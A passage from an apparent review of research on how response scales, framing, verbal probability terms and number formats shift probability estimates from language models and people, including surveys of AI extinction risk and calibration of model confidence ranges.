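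The studies also used different scales. Jhang did not test a 0–20 scale, and converting a percentage to that scale only requires dividing by five, which is much easier than converting it to thirteenths. Where the studies overlap, they agree that confidence was less informative on ranges such as 0–73 than on 0–100. A 0–20 scale may therefore be reasonable for sorting answers by confidence, but it is poor for estimating rare events because its lowest value above zero corresponds to 5%.

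### Yes or no, agreement, or a probability

A bigger change is to ask for a different type of answer. In *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues gave GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and o4-mini the statement that one business model was better than another. They asked for a yes or no, a rating on a five-point agreement scale, or a probability from 0 to 100, and repeated each version 20 times.

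GPT-4o-mini almost always answered "No" when it had to choose between yes and no, but leaned towards yes on the other two scales. Answers from o4-mini were more consistent. When Camuffo and colleagues used preset thresholds to convert all the answers to yes or no, the three scales agreed only slightly more often than expected by chance.

Some disagreement between these versions would be reasonable. Someone who thinks a statement is 60% likely to be true can answer "Yes" every time, and someone can agree strongly that one plan is slightly better, so an agreement rating isn't a probability either. But neither point explains why a model would nearly always say "No" to a statement and then give it a probability above 50%. Replacing the yes-or-no question with a 50% threshold could therefore reverse the result from GPT-4o-mini. It is unclear how common such reversals are, because the experiment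 used only one pair of business models and three language models that their developer has since replaced.

A scale can also offer a list of values instead of an empty field. Garzón, Baron and colleagues (2026), in *From Demographics to Survey Anchors*, had Qwen3-14B predict how individual Europeans over 50 had answered a survey. Two questions asked people how likely they were to live to a certain age and to work full-time after 63. In one version, the model chose from multiples of 10 from 0 to 100, and in the other it could give any number in that range.

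Answers from the fixed list clustered on a few values, while free entry gave a smoother spread and performed better. So fewer options don't always lead to more varied answers, although they did on the 0–20 confidence scale. The experiment can't separate the effect of the steps from the effect of the labels, because only the free-entry version explained what 0 and 100 meant. In that version's question about work, as printed, both 0 and 100 mean that the person will not be working full-time.

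### Labels, order and direction

People rated their success in life differently when the same eleven-point scale ran from −5 to +5 instead of 0 to 10, even though the verbal labels stayed the same. A similar test on language models would have to change only the numbers and keep the labels and the number of options fixed. The studies of confidence scales come close, but they also change how many values are available or where the round numbers fall.

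To test the effect of direction, Dai and Wang reversed the labels for GPT-5.2, so that the lowest number meant certainty and the highest meant no confidence, and repeated the general knowledge questions. The ratio of meta-d′ to d′, which is meant to adjust for how hard the task is, fell from 0.94 to 0.91 on the 0–100 scale and from 0.97 to 0.94 on the 0–20 scale.

GPT-5.2 must have followed the new labels almost every time. If it had kept writing 95 for the answers it was surest of, its confidence would have appeared higher for wrong answers than for right ones. Its preference for 95 on the usual scale is therefore not just a habit of writing 95 whenever it is asked for its confidence. The ratio is harder to interpret, because Dai and Wang also calculate d′ from the confidence numbers, using a different cut-off, whereas in psychology d′ normally measures performance on the task itself.

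Earlier research tested the order of verbal options. In *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?*, Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2023) paired opinion questions from a large American survey with changed versions, making 2,578 pairs. Some changes reversed the options, removed the middle one or added "don't know". Others turned the question into a statement to agree with, or replaced "not allowed" with "forbidden". The researchers put each question 50 times to nine models, mostly versions of Llama 2 and GPT-3.5.

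People tend to choose options near the top of a written list and to agree with statements. None of the nine models followed the human pattern for every type of change to the questions, and some shifted their answers significantly in the opposite direction. Larger models were not consistently more or less affected than smaller ones.

Tjuatja and colleagues also tested changes that don't affect people's answers, such as typing errors and scrambled letters inside words. Every model's answers shifted significantly after at least some of these. So a model that changes its answer when the options are reversed may not prefer the first option, because it might change its answer after any small edit. The models are now several generations old, so the size of these effects is weak evidence about current ones. But comparing changes to the scale with harmless edits is still a good way to distinguish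 a specific effect of the scale from general instability.

Camuffo and colleagues found that newer language models can also be sensitive to order. When they kept the labels A and B but swapped which business model appeared first, the answers of GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and o4-mini all shifted to some extent, with GPT-4o-mini changing the least.

### Scores for written work

Models that grade text usually score it on a fixed scale, but scores on the same scale may not be comparable. Camuffo and colleagues had four models score a description of a new company on ten criteria, each from 0 to 100. The models scored each criterion in a separate prompt in one version and filled in all ten scores on one form in the other.

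Across 30 repeats, GPT-4o's scores for the structure of the description differed by about 15 points between the two versions. GPT-5's scores for products and services differed by nearly 10, but its scores for the company's viability hardly changed. Changing the order of the criteria also shifted scores by up to 12 points for GPT-4o-mini and 4.5 for GPT-5. After giving one criterion an 80, a model may use that number as a reference point for the next, as in the anchoring experiments, but these results don't separate anchoring from other effects of scoring the criteria on the same form.

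The amount of reasoning can change scores too. When GPT-5 compared two business plans, its average score rose from 54.6 with little reasoning to 65.0 with a lot. So if two texts were scored with different forms or settings, a five-point gap between them is weak evidence that they differ in quality.

*Calibrating LLM Judges* (Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) used three kinds of scale for comparing two texts. Llama models named the better text, Qwen models scored each text from 0 to 10 with up to one decimal, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b chose one of five verdicts, from "A is significantly better" to "B is significantly better". A model that has to name a winner can't report a tie, and whole-number scores will produce more ties than scores with decimals. Because each family of models used its own scale, differences in their results could come from the models or the scales.

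Radharapu and colleagues also asked for confidence in each verdict from 0 to 100, and compared these numbers with a measure of confidence that needs no response scale. They trained a linear probe, a small program that predicts from the model's internal state whether its verdict is correct. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the average gap between confidence and accuracy on questions with a correct answer was 0.131 for the written numbers and 0.025 for the probe. On RewardBench, an easier set of comparisons that the probe had not seen in training, the written numbers had the smaller gap, 0.045 compared with 0.067. The probe's confidence was too low there, while the model tended to write high numbers, which suited questions it usually got right. Training the probe required 4,000 verdicts that the researchers could check, and using it requires access to the model's internal state, which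 most commercial developers don't provide.

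## Framing: the same facts in other words

Two questions can have the same facts, unit and response scale but different wording. Suppose a manager tells a model that 60% of a company's past projects succeeded and asks how likely the next one is to succeed. A colleague asks the same question but tells the model that 40% failed. If every project either succeeded or failed, the two figures mean the same thing, and the model should give both people the same answer.

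Small changes can break this equivalence. If the company abandoned some projects halfway, a 40% failure rate no longer implies a 60% success rate. "Only 60% succeeded" adds an opinion, and "the sales team says 60% succeeded" adds a source that may be unreliable. These additions can justify a different answer, so a strict framing test leaves them out. It also keeps the final question the same, because asking about success in one version and failure in the other would be a second change.

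Most framing experiments with language models record a choice or a piece of advice. Few of them measure whether the model's estimate moves.

### A sure outcome or a gamble

In 1981, Tversky and Kahneman showed that people tend to take a sure option when a question describes the outcomes as gains, and to gamble when it describes the same outcomes as losses. Chandramouli and Gernand (2026), in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, tested this on models that answered without reasoning first. In one of their four stories, an outbreak threatens 600 people. The sure option saves 200, while the gamble has a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and otherwise saves nobody. The loss version describes the same sure option as 400 people dying.

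All six models chose the sure option less often under loss wording than under gain wording, by 27 to 79 percentage points. The gap was largest for Llama 4 Maverick, which chose the sure option 84% of the time under gain wording and 5% under loss wording. It was smallest for Gemini 2.5 Flash, at 97% and 70%.

Chandramouli and Gernand point out that the two versions of the outbreak story may not be strictly equivalent. "200 people are saved" doesn't mention the other 400, so a reader could take it to mean at least 200, which would make the sure option better than the gamble. The story also closely resembles a famous problem of Tversky and Kahneman's, which the models may have seen in training. When GPT-4.1 could read two cards of extra information about the options, its gap fell from 62 points to 11, and nearly all of the remaining gap came from the outbreak story. But the cards mostly listed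 drawbacks of the gamble, so they may have pushed the model towards the sure option without making it less sensitive to the wording.

Rewording the stories without changing their frame also changed the gap, by 7 to 50 points across three versions, depending on the model. A gap measured with one wording is therefore a poor predictor of the gap with another.

Framing can also shift a model's probabilities without changing its choice. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) tested Jev, a model that returns a probability for each option along with its choice. In one version of a problem with a sure option and a gamble, all 1,000 answers favoured the sure option under both wordings, but describing the outcomes as losses lowered the probability of the gamble by 10.67 points on average, the opposite of the usual human pattern. These are probabilities of picking each option, not estimates of how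 likely an event is.

### Advice when the probability is given

Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, tested framing in questions closer to the ones users ask. They wrote 240 scenarios about health, money, careers and legal disputes. In one, a user is thinking of putting $8,000 of their $20,000 savings into a friend's startup. The gain version gives a 60% chance that this will lead to a positive financial outcome, and the loss version gives a 40% chance that it will not. Both end with "What should I do?"

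Seven models had to answer yes, no or uncertain, and rate the action's risk and their own confidence from 1 to 5. Their recommendations differed between gain and loss wording in 32.4% of comparisons, ranging from 21.6% for Qwen3-VL-235B to 63.3% for GPT-4o-mini. Models switched directly between yes and no in only 0.63%. In the most common change, a model answered uncertain under gain wording and no under loss wording.

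Random variation explains little of this. In a smaller test with three models, repeated answers to the same wording disagreed 7.1% of the time, compared with 34.3% for answers to different wordings. Three raters who did not know which wording each reply answered judged that replies to loss wording presented the action as riskier (3.51 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.24).

The effect on the risk rating was largest when success was unlikely.

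| Chance of success | Number in the loss version | Rise in risk rating under loss wording | Change in confidence rating under loss wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80% | 0.535 | +0.794 |
| 40% | 60% | 0.287 | +0.555 |
| 60% | 40% | 0.209 | +0.194 |
| 80% | 20% | 0.109 | −0.138 |

This pattern rules out the simple explanation that the models overlooked the "not" in the loss version. If they had, they would have read an 80% chance of not succeeding as an 80% chance of success, and the risk rating would have fallen in the first row and risen most in the last. The results fit better with models giving extra weight to a large number attached to a bad outcome, although Zhang and colleagues did not test this directly.

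GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both reason before they answer, but they still changed their recommendations in about a third of comparisons. Yet according to Chandramouli and Gernand, a 2026 study of 20 models by Ge and colleagues found that reasoning models were largely insensitive to framing when choosing between risky options. The tasks may explain the difference. A model can calculate the average outcome of a gamble and compare it with the sure option, but it can't calculate whether someone should invest in a friend's startup.

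These results don't show that the models' probability estimates changed, because the prompt supplied the probability. A model could use a 60% chance of success in both versions and still give more cautious advice in one. The risk rating doesn't show this either, since it can reflect how bad a failure would be as well as how likely it is. Some of the change in advice may be reasonable, because a user who mentions the chance of failure may be more worried about it, and the scenarios contain little information about what the user wants. This reason is weaker when a program writes the prompt and the wording reveals nothing about anyone's wishes. Stating both probabilities in every prompt removed most of the difference.

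### When the estimate itself moves

Jhang measured the effect of framing on an estimate, using matched problems that give either success rates or failure rates but all ask for the overall probability of success. In an exploratory experiment with three such pairs on each of four small response scales, the average framing asymmetry was zero for the reasoning model gpt-oss-120b. It was about 7 percentage points for Gemma 4 26B, 11 for Qwen3-8B, 13 for GPT-4o-mini and 22 for Nemotron 3.5 120B.

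A single kind of mistake could produce gaps of this size. If the correct answer is 43%, a model that calculates the overall failure rate but doesn't subtract it from 100 will answer 57%, which is 14 points too high. Making this mistake on all three problems would give an average asymmetry of 12 points, close to the results for Qwen3-8B and GPT-4o-mini. Other errors, such as converting a percentage incorrectly to the unusual scales, could give the same average.

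A later experiment, which Jhang preregistered, tested four models on eight matched pairs. When the models gave a single direct estimate, the average asymmetry was 9.2 points, almost all of it from Gemma. The average error was 7.89 points, or about 31.6 in total across the four models. Gemma's error fell by 31.5 points when it gave several weighted estimates instead of one, so it must have been at least 31.5 at first. That leaves almost no error, and therefore almost no asymmetry, for the other three models, so Gemma's asymmetry must have been about 37 points.

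Nemotron had the largest asymmetry in the first experiment and almost none in the second, so a model's result on one set of prompts is weak evidence of how it will respond to another. Prompting the models to do the arithmetic step by step reduced the average asymmetry to 0.00. This suggests that the large gaps arose because the models failed to do the calculation, and that the wording did not change what they could work out from the figures.

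The finding may not extend to uncertain estimates. A manager who asks about next year's project gives the model a success rate along with facts about the staff, budget and deadline, and no formula combines them. Writing out the arithmetic therefore can't guarantee the same answer to two wordings of the question. Neither the advice experiment nor the matched problems show how much a forecast would change if the past record were stated as a failure rate.

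### Learning a fact and hearing a claim

Some changes of wording look like framing but alter the evidence. Suppose the ground is wet and people are carrying umbrellas, which suggests that it has rained. If a water festival is taking place nearby, rain becomes less likely. If someone only says there is a festival, the probability of rain should fall by less, because the person could be wrong.

*Hearsay or Fact?* (Jhang, 2026) measured this difference in 15 configurations of language models. Each item had a short description of a scene, a statement about it, and two human-written sentences, one making the statement more likely and the other less likely. The models gave the probability of the statement before and after each sentence, in separate conversations. One version introduced the sentence with "Here is something else you learned", and the other with "Someone said that".

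The measure is the average movement in the expected direction. A model that goes from 50% to 70% after the supporting sentence, and from 50% to 40% after the opposing one, has moved by 20 and 10 points, or 15 on average. The models moved by 16 to 29 points when the prompt stated the sentence as a fact. When the prompt reported it as someone's claim, the movement was 2.0 to 8.9 points smaller in 13 configurations, but not significantly smaller in gpt-oss-120b or Qwen3.5-4B.

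Careful reasoning would also produce a reduction. Suppose a respondent thinks that an anonymous claim has a probability r of being true, and would return to the earlier estimate if it were false:

estimate after the claim = r × estimate after the fact + (1 − r) × earlier estimate

If the earlier estimate is 50%, the fact would raise it to 75%, and r is 0.8, then the claim should raise it to 70%. That is a movement of 20 points instead of 25, so the share that remains equals r. The table shows this share for five of the models, calculated from the average movements.

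| Model | Movement after a fact | Movement after a claim | Share kept, all sentences | Share kept, supporting | Share kept, opposing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 25.3 | 19.9 | 79% | 90% | 67% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 22.0 | 18.9 | 86% | 94% | 75% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high effort | 28.3 | 24.2 | 86% | 89% | 82% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 17.6 | 16.7 | 95% | 90% | 99% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 20.0 | 15.2 | 76% | 33% | 100% |

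Overall shares of 76% to 95% are plausible levels of trust in an ordinary remark about an everyday scene. The lower trust that GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 show in opposing sentences can also be sensible, since a sentence that conflicts with the scene is less likely to be true. OLMo-2's behavior is harder to defend, because it mostly disregarded claims that supported a statement but treated opposing claims as established facts.

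Discounting cannot explain every answer. In one example, the scene shows college football players during a game, and the opposing claim is that the players are all 10 years old. Gemma 4 26B first gave the statement about the scene a probability of 80%. Its answer fell to 0% when the prompt stated the players' age as a fact, but rose to 100% when someone merely said it. Giving the claim no weight should have left the answer at 80%. A rise to 100% makes sense only if hearing the claim makes it less believable than before.

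That can happen in conversation, since people sometimes say "someone said" to suggest that they doubt what follows, as Jhang notes, and models may have learned this from text. Movement in the wrong direction was more common after claims than after facts in all seven configurations where the paper compares the two. For GPT-6.1 Sol, the share was 9.2% after facts and 11.7% after claims, or about 22 and 28 of 240 sentences.

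Noise could more simply explain at least part of that rise. The estimates before and after each sentence came from separate conversations, so they would differ slightly even if the sentence had no effect. When discounting has shrunk a movement to a few points, a small random difference is more likely to reverse its direction. Many of the reversals after stated facts were no larger than 10 points, which is about how much the small local models' answers differed when the same prompt was run twice.

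Rational discounting could therefore account for most of the average difference, so it would be a mistake to call the whole difference a framing effect. Doubt implied by the phrase could add to the difference on some items. It is unclear whether the models discount by the right amount, because nobody has collected people's estimates for the same items and the prompts include no information about the speaker's reliability. The comparison also covers only two phrases, one of which implies that the sentence is true by presenting it as something "you learned".

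### What "unlikely" means as a number

Models often express a probability in words, and a reader then has to guess the number. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) asked 19 models to give a probability for each of eleven expressions, from "impossible" to "certain". They compared the answers with averages that Mosteller and Youtz had compiled from 20 studies of people.

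The models put the words in the same order as people do, and gave almost exactly 0, 50 and 100 for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". They gave higher numbers than people did for most of the other words. The largest difference was for "possible", which averaged about 51 in the models and 37 in people. The human average combines two readings of the word, since some people take "possible" to mean a probability near zero and others one near 50%.

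Number words create a framing problem of their own. "The project is likely to succeed" and "the project is unlikely to fail" should convey the same chance of success, but they do so only if the numbers for "likely" and "unlikely" add up to 100. Petridis and colleagues measured the gap for pairs of opposites:

gap = average for the word + average for its opposite − 100

| Pair | Gap in models | Gap in people |
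|---|---|---|
| Very unlikely / very likely | −4.3 | −7 |
| Improbable / probable | −8.8 | −16 |
| Unlikely / likely | −4.3 | −15 |

For people, "unlikely to fail" therefore implies a chance of success 15 points higher than "likely to succeed" does. For the models, the difference is only about 4 points. The models use the words more consistently than people do, but that doesn't help a reader who attaches different probabilities to them. If a model uses "unlikely" for higher probabilities than a patient does, a patient who reads that side effects are unlikely will think the risk is lower than the model's estimate.

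The experiment presents the words without the subject they always have in real sentences. Petridis and colleagues report that earlier work by Belem and colleagues found that a model gives the same expression a higher number when it accompanies a statement the model treats as true, and that this effect is larger in models than in people. A model could then give a doctor's "unlikely" different numbers depending on whether it already treats the diagnosis as true.

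Asking for an explanation made most models' answers less variable but did not remove the upward shift. In a few cases it introduced new errors. GPT-5.4 nano sometimes reversed the scale and gave 90% for "impossible". gpt-oss-20b once gave 1% for "almost certain" because it had judged how likely the text of the prompt was to occur in ordinary writing.

### From a number to a word and back

A model may receive an estimate as a number and pass it on as a word, which another model or program may turn back into a number. Petridis and colleagues tested this by giving each model a number from 0 to 100, asking for a word or short phrase that described it, and then asking in a separate conversation what number that phrase meant. A model that turns 70 into "likely" and "likely" into 75 has an error of 5 points.

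The average error was 4.5 points for GPT-5.5, 6.6 for Claude Opus 4.5, 15.0 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 26.8 for GPT-5.4 nano. Answering 50 every time, regardless of the original number, would give an average error of 25. GPT-5.4 nano and three small open models did worse than that. The answers from one of those open models, Mistral-7B, had no statistically detectable relation to the original numbers.

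Some error is unavoidable because a model has a limited number of phrases to choose from. If its answers take k different values, the average error is at least 25/k. GPT-5.5 used 15 values, so its minimum error was about 1.7 points. The remaining 2.8 points came from inconsistent or uneven use of its phrases.

The experiment starts from a number, so it doesn't show whether a word would stay the same if it were converted to a number and back. GPT-5.4 gave almost the same phrase every time it was given the same number, while the 8-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model typically gave about three different phrases in five attempts. The same model also did both conversions, from number to words and back. When one model writes "probable" and another reads it, differences in how they use such words could add to the error.

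## Probabilities of rare events, risk estimates and forecasts

People usually ask about a risk because the harm would be large, even when the probability is tiny. A whole-percent scale handles tiny probabilities badly because its smallest answer above zero is 1%. Someone who thinks a disaster has a one-in-a-thousand chance and someone who thinks it has a one-in-a-million chance must both answer 0% or 1%. If the disaster would cost $1 billion, the expected loss is $1 million by the first estimate and $1,000 by the second, but an answer of 1% implies $10 million.

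Errors in small probabilities are also easy to overlook. An increase of one percentage point raises the expected loss by 2% if the original estimate is 50%, but makes it 11 times as large if the original estimate is 0.1%.

A response scale can rule out the right answer. In one experiment in *Effects of likelihood framing on side effect expectations and nocebo side effects*, participants read that side effects had a likelihood of 0.1% for one medicine or 0.01% for another, then rated their own risk in whole percentages. The lowest answer above zero, 1%, was 10 times the stated risk for the first medicine and 100 times the stated risk for the second. Participants generally rated their risk well above the stated figure, and for these two medicines the scale may have caused some of the excess.

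### Four ways to write a probability

Besides a percentage, people can express a probability as "1 in N", as odds, or as a natural frequency, which is a number of cases in a group of a given size. For a probability p between 0 and 1, the conversions are:

percentage = 100 × p

N in "1 in N" = 1/p

odds against = (1 − p)/p to 1

cases in a group of M = p × M

| Percentage | 1 in N | Odds against | Cases in a million |
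|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 in 2 | 1 to 1 | 500,000 |
| 20% | 1 in 5 | 4 to 1 | 200,000 |
| 5% | 1 in 20 | 19 to 1 | 50,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 100 | 99 to 1 | 10,000 |
| 0.1% | 1 in 1,000 | 999 to 1 | 1,000 |
| 0.0001% | 1 in 1,000,000 | 999,999 to 1 | 1 |

A 1 in 5 chance is 20%, while odds of 5 to 1 against mean a 1 in 6 chance, or 16.7%. People often call the first "odds" too. The difference hardly matters for rare events, since a 1 in 1,000 chance and odds of 1,000 to 1 against are almost the same.

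As with minutes per task and tasks per hour, the result depends on whether you average before or after converting, and here the gap can be very large. Suppose one forecaster says 1 in 10 and another says 1 in 1,000. Averaging the two probabilities gives 5.05%, or about 1 in 20. Averaging the N in "1 in N" gives 505, or about 0.2%, which is roughly 25 times lower. Medians largely avoid this problem because the middle answer stays in the middle after conversion.

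### 5% or 1 in 15 million

The largest known effect of this sort comes from a survey about human extinction. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on dangers that could end humanity (*Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*). The participants were experts on those dangers and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. The institute also surveyed 912 college graduates. The table gives each group's median probability of extinction by 2100, from any cause and from AI.

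| Group and format | Any cause | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Experts, percentage | 6% | 3% |
| Superforecasters, percentage | 1% | 0.38% |
| Public, percentage | 5% | 2% |
| Public, "1 in X" | 1 in 15 million | 1 in 30 million |

The last row comes from a follow-up survey of people from the same public sample. They first saw ten examples of probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming president of the United States (1 in 10 million). They then filled in X in "a 1-in-X chance". The median for extinction from any cause fell by a factor of 750,000 (0.05 × 15,000,000), and the median for extinction from AI fell by a factor of 600,000. Since these are medians, averaging in different formats can't explain the gap.

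The new unit and the examples were introduced together, so either could have caused the change. Someone typing a large X may think mainly of choosing a big number, and may not care whether it is a thousand or a million. The examples make 1 in 20 look extremely high by placing it near a coin toss. The median estimate was also lower than the chance of the newborn becoming president. If the examples had simply pulled answers towards them, the median would have fallen among them, so people may instead have compared extinction with the examples and decided that it was even less likely.

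Adding two groups would separate the effect of the examples from that of the answer format. One would answer as "1 in X" without examples, and the other would answer in percentages after seeing the same examples as percentages (0.00001% for the newborn). If the examples cause most of the drop, the second group's estimates should fall sharply too. The experiment also tested only members of the public. Experts and superforecasters may have firmer views and more practice with small numbers, but even a much weaker effect could change their estimates a hundredfold.

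### Adding small numbers to the scale

Older experiments changed the answer options but not the question. In *Probability, Danger, and Coercion*, a mid-1990s study by Slovic and Monahan, 191 people, mostly students, read 32 short descriptions of patients with mental illness. They estimated the probability that each patient would harm someone in the next three years, then said whether the patient was dangerous and whether to force treatment if the patient refused it.

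One group chose an estimate from a scale of 0% to 100% in steps of ten. The other group's scale added "less than 1 chance in 1,000", 1 in 1,000, 1%, 2% and 5%, and ended at "greater than 40%". The average estimate was 44% on the ordinary scale and 12% on the scale with small numbers.

The top option accounts for some of that fall, because a participant who thought the chance was 80% had to pick the same option as one who thought it was 45%. But it can't explain why answers of 10% or less made up 10.8% of the total on the ordinary scale and 67.7% on the other.

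The judgments that followed changed much less. The share of patients called dangerous fell from 37.0% to 30.5%, and the share participants would force into treatment fell from 48.6% to 40.4%. Participants typically began calling patients dangerous at 60% on the ordinary scale and at 20% on the small-number scale. Both thresholds were about three-fifths of the way up the list of options.

So people seem to have chosen a position on the scale that matched their sense of danger and reported the number printed there. The two groups ranked the patients almost identically, with a correlation of 0.95 between their average estimates. A hospital could therefore use either scale to decide which patients to examine first. But a rule to detain everyone above 50% would be meaningless unless the hospital knew which scale produced the number.

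Slovic, Monahan and MacGregor (2000), in *Violence Risk Assessment and Risk Communication*, gave summaries of actual cases to forensic psychologists and psychiatrists, 409 of whom replied. These professionals also gave lower estimates when the response scale had finer steps at the low end. Neither instruction in making such judgments nor asking for frequencies removed the effect.

### Why "20 out of 100" sounds worse than 20%

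Slovic and colleagues also found that clinicians gave lower numbers on frequency scales than on probability scales, yet judged a patient as riskier when the same likelihood came from a frequency scale. Both findings make sense if "20 out of 100 patients" feels more alarming than "20% likely", because a clinician then needs a smaller number to express the same alarm. The researchers suggest that frequencies bring more frightening images to mind. The difference can affect decisions. *Communicating Violence Risk* reports that clinicians were more likely to keep a patient in hospital after reading the frequency.

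Studies on other subjects also show that asking for a frequency can lower people's estimates, while stating a risk as a frequency can make it seem higher. In *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale*, people asked how many slopes or days out of 100 would have an avalanche sometimes gave lower estimates than people asked for a percentage. Estimates did not differ significantly between slopes and days. In *Communicating personalized risks from COVID-19*, 700 people rated how high various risks of death were on a slider without numbers. With no other information, they rated the frequency as a higher risk than the equivalent percentage at all five levels of risk, for example "10 in 1,000" as higher than 1%.

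Context mattered far more than format in that experiment. Describing the patient removed most of the difference between frequencies and percentages. Participants even rated a 0.1% risk for an 85-year-old man with two health conditions above a 20% risk for a healthy 30-year-old man. Format seems to matter most when people have only a number to go on, as they often do with an unprecedented disaster.

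### What AI researchers mean by 5%

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) casts doubt on a much-quoted figure about the risk from AI. It reports a survey of 2,778 AI researchers, run in the fall of 2023 for the research group AI Impacts. Each respondent was asked one of three questions about the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power: one about advances in AI in general, one about humans failing to control AI, and one about the next 100 years. All respondents were also asked a fourth question, about "extremely bad" outcomes of that kind. The median answer was 10% for one of the four questions and 5% for each of the others.

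AI Impacts' *FAQ* argues against the idea that many of these researchers may have meant something like one in a million and written 5% because it was a small number on a percentage scale. A respondent who had such a tiny probability in mind and had to give a whole number would write 0 or 1. Many respondents also gave 10% or more, and it is hard to read all of those answers as tiny. If 5% were a slip, further thought should have lowered the estimates, but researchers who had thought a lot about the effects of very capable AI gave numbers similar to or somewhat higher than those from researchers who had not.

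The argument about 0 and 1 depends on respondents having started with a number. Slovic and Monahan's participants apparently started with a feeling and then found a place for it on the scale. A researcher who feels that extinction is "unlikely but possible" could arrive at 5% the same way. The high answers are harder to dismiss and are good evidence that many researchers see a substantial risk, but they don't show that the median respondent's 5% is accurate.

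Agreement between the four questions doesn't settle the matter either, because all four asked for percentages. Such answers also cluster on round values, so quite different beliefs can produce the same answer of 5%. The research organisation Rethink Priorities (2024) reports that in one of its earlier surveys of Americans, the most common estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was about 1%, while the median was about 15%. AI Impacts accepts that many answers of 0% and 1% might stand for tiny fractions of a percent, but notes that replacing them with such fractions would not change its median.

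### Dates that depend on the question

The same researchers' forecasts of when AI would overtake people varied widely with the wording. They gave a 50% chance that machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers by 2047, but the date moved to 2116 when the question was about every *occupation*. The 69-year gap is surprising because an occupation is largely a collection of tasks.

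Grace and colleagues point out that the questions differed in other ways. Only the question about tasks included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. Before answering the question about occupations, respondents considered four specific jobs and named one they expected to be among the last to be automated. Imagining a job that is hard to automate could lead respondents to give a later date, much as reading a list of rare events could lower a probability estimate.

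A cleaner comparison asked about the same milestone in two ways. Half the respondents gave the number of years until the chance of reaching it was 10%, 50% and 90%. The others gave the chance of reaching it within fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. The researchers fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers and averaged the curves. For the question about tasks, the averaged curve reached 50% at 17 years when people supplied the years and at 34 years when they supplied the probabilities.

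Counting from 2023, those are 2040 and 2057. The published date of 2047 weights both versions equally, and Grace and colleagues don't know which is more accurate. Earlier editions of the survey found an effect in the same direction, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

### When a share of a panel becomes a probability

A number can also be misinterpreted after the respondent gives it. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly asks specialists for forecasts through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). One question described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress and asked what percentage of the panel would pick each description as the best match at the end of 2030. The average answer for rapid progress was 23%. The institute then announced that experts saw a 23% chance of rapid progress, treating the expected share of the panel as a probability.

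As *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) points out, a predicted share of votes is not a probability. A candidate whom everyone expects to win 55% of the vote may be almost certain to win the election. For LEAP, the relation between the two is:

expected share = q × a + (1 − q) × b

Here q is the probability of rapid progress, a is the share of the panel that would choose "rapid" if it happened, and b is the share that would choose "rapid" if it didn't. Someone with q = 10%, a = 95% and b = 15% expects 23% of the panel to choose "rapid". Someone with q = 20%, a = 75% and b = 10% gives the same answer, even though they think rapid progress is twice as likely.

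One of the LEAP researchers replied that asking about the panel's future verdict lets researchers score a forecast that has no objective outcome. That is an advantage, and the institute has kept the question, but its report now gives 23% as the predicted share of panellists.

The post also objects to the choice of scenarios because even the slow one has AI doing about half of all freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours, which could lead respondents to expect more progress than they otherwise would. The LEAP researcher answered that "best match" leaves room for slower outcomes, and that some panellists thought the slow scenario had already happened. Nobody can tell how much the scenarios changed the answers without a second version of the question for comparison.

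### How wide a model's ranges are

Language models' estimates are easier to check against existing statistics than on questions about extinction or the state of AI in 2030. In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026) asked eleven models 400 questions about personality, health, jobs and pay. They calculated the answers from large datasets, choosing figures that did not appear word for word in publications. For each question, the models gave an estimate and a range meant to have a 95% chance of containing the true value.

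The ranges contained the true value 9% to 44% of the time, depending on the model and how much it reasoned. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 42.6%, GPT-5.2 20.0% and Claude Haiku 4.5 9.5%. Sampling error in the datasets can't account for many of the misses, because even with the minimum group size of 500 people, a measured share of 40% has a standard error of only 2.2 percentage points.

More reasoning made the ranges wider overall, but didn't significantly improve how often they contained the true value. Web search made the estimates worse on average. On matched questions, the median error rose by 140% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and by 77% for Gemini 3 Pro. One possible reason is that the searches returned figures for a related but different group of people, which acted as misleading anchors, but Hobor and colleagues did not test this.

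They did test a statistical correction called conformal prediction. It uses questions with known answers to measure how far the truth lies from each estimate, relative to the width of the model's range:

score = |true value − estimate| / width of the range

Suppose a model estimates 20% with a range from 17% to 23%, and the true value is 32%. The estimate is off by 12 points and the range is 6 points wide, so the score is 12/6 = 2. If the method picks 2 as its multiplier, each new range extends twice the original range's width on either side of the estimate, so this one becomes 8% to 32%. After the correction, most sets of ranges contained the true value close to 95% of the time.

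The drawback of the correction is wider ranges. Hobor and colleagues set aside 30 of the 100 questions in each dataset for it, and with 30 scores the formula for a 95% range selects the largest, so one bad miss can stretch all the ranges in that group. The method also assumes that new questions resemble the old ones, which nobody can check for an unprecedented catastrophe. It can also fail on small numbers. With the same multiplier, a range from 0.5% to 1.5% around an estimate of 1% would become −1% to 3%, which is too wide to distinguish a chance of one in a thousand from one in a million.

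### Too low on health, too high elsewhere

On the health survey in the same study, the models' median estimate was 18.0%, compared with a true median of 40.3%. Hobor and colleagues call this anchoring towards low values, although no number in the question pulled the estimates down. The models beat a constant guess of 50% on 97.5% of the conditions that affected fewer than 20% of people, but on only 57.8% of those that affected more than half.

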